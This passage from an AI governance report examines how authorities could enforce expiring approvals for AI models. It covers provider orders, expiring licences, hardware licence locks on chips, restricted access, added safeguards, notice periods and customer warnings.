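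Companies that run open-weight models for customers are easier to control, because authorities can find them and they have contracts and business to lose. Google Cloud, for example, offers a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a managed service. A European authority might have trouble enforcing an order against DeepSeek but could order Google to stop offering the model in the EU. It could also order banks, hospitals and other businesses to stop running their own copies. Such orders would do little to stop criminals, who are the main concern if the model is good at hacking.

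Licence terms are currently the weakest of these methods. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. About 61% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which give users broad rights to use, change and share the model. Only 21% had an acceptable use policy.

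A developer could write a licence that ends on a fixed date unless the developer renews it. This would work only for future releases, since people who already have a model under a permissive licence can keep using it. Chae and colleagues point out that these licences rely on copyright, which may not protect model weights at all. Developers also usually can't see who is running a copy. An expiring licence would therefore mainly influence companies that are careful about legal compliance, and those companies would probably obey an authority's order anyway.

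Before a developer releases a model's weights, an authority should ask whether the model would still be acceptable after several years of better elicitation and with all its safeguards removed. If the answer is no, an expiry date would not make the release safe.

### Chips that need a licence to run

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses offline licensing, a way to enforce rules through hardware. Manufacturers would build a cryptographic lock into high-performance AI chips, and a chip would work only while it held a valid licence. If the licences had end dates, the owner would have to renew them periodically, and a chip would stop working if the authority refused.

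A licence lock on a chip would control every calculation the chip does, not just those for an expired model. Running an expired model takes the same kinds of calculation as running an approved one. If an authority let a data centre's licences lapse because of one model, it would also stop every other model there, including any that read scans for a hospital.

The threat could still help an authority deal with a data centre that openly kept selling an expired model. It would need to know which models the centre was running. O'Gara and colleagues describe separate methods that might let data centre owners prove this without revealing confidential data, but those need more research too.

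The locks would apply to very few chips, since high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. This makes the idea less intrusive than it first appears. But ordinary computers, which can run small open-weight models, would have no lock, and neither would the AI chips that companies already own. Manufacturers would also have to make the locks hard to break, even for attackers as capable as a foreign government.

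### Measures short of withdrawal

An authority has options besides renewing an approval in full or switching the model off, and the best response depends on why the approval ended.

| Why the approval ended | Suggested first response |
| --- | --- |
| The authority has not finished its review | Existing customers keep access, but the developer accepts no new ones |
| The developer did not apply, or sent poor evidence | The service ends after a fixed period of notice |
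| The review found a weakness that the developer can fix | The developer removes the affected tool or adds a safeguard, and the reviewer tests the model again |
| The review found a severe danger that no available safeguard can contain | The developer withdraws the model at once and keeps it for authorised reviewers |

The EU can already order the last of these for general-purpose models, and the others would be easier to justify in most cases.

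**Restricted access.** In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, to save computing capacity. An authority could require the same when a review runs late. Existing customers could keep using the model, but no new ones would come to depend on it. The restriction would not stop a criminal who was already a customer. For a model with dangerous skills, the developer could instead check each customer's identity and purpose, as Google does for the versions of Gemini it offers for cybersecurity work.

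A developer can add safeguards without changing the weights, such as by adding a filter, removing the web browser or lowering the token budget. AISI's tests suggest that lowering the budget could greatly reduce a model's ability to hack. But a hurried safeguard may fail, so the reviewer has to test the new arrangement before treating the problem as solved. Users of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards.

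Developers' own notice periods are a reasonable guide to how long a grace period businesses need. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised ones, though previews sometimes get as little as two weeks, and it makes an exception for safety. In practice, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

If the grace period begins only after the approval ends, every approval in effect lasts longer than its official length. If the grace period has to fit inside a one-year approval, the review has to start early. For example, if customers need six months' notice and a review takes three months, the review would have to start three months after the model's release, when there would be little new evidence. With 60 days' notice, it could start after seven months. An authority could use the shorter notice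 for ordinary software and offer more time to hospitals and others that are slow to switch.

An authority could let the model stay in service but require the developer to warn customers that its approval has ended. OpenAI already publishes its models' shutdown dates in a form that software can read, and approval dates could go in the same place. Customers' software could then check them automatically, as in Saparning's plan. Warnings suit cases where the main risk is that careful users rely on outdated evidence. They don't deter misuse, and might help attackers find models with known weaknesses.

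For an open-weight model, a warning on the download page may be the only measure that reaches individual users. It would have to explain what the review found, because people with a working copy have little reason to stop using it just because a date has passed.
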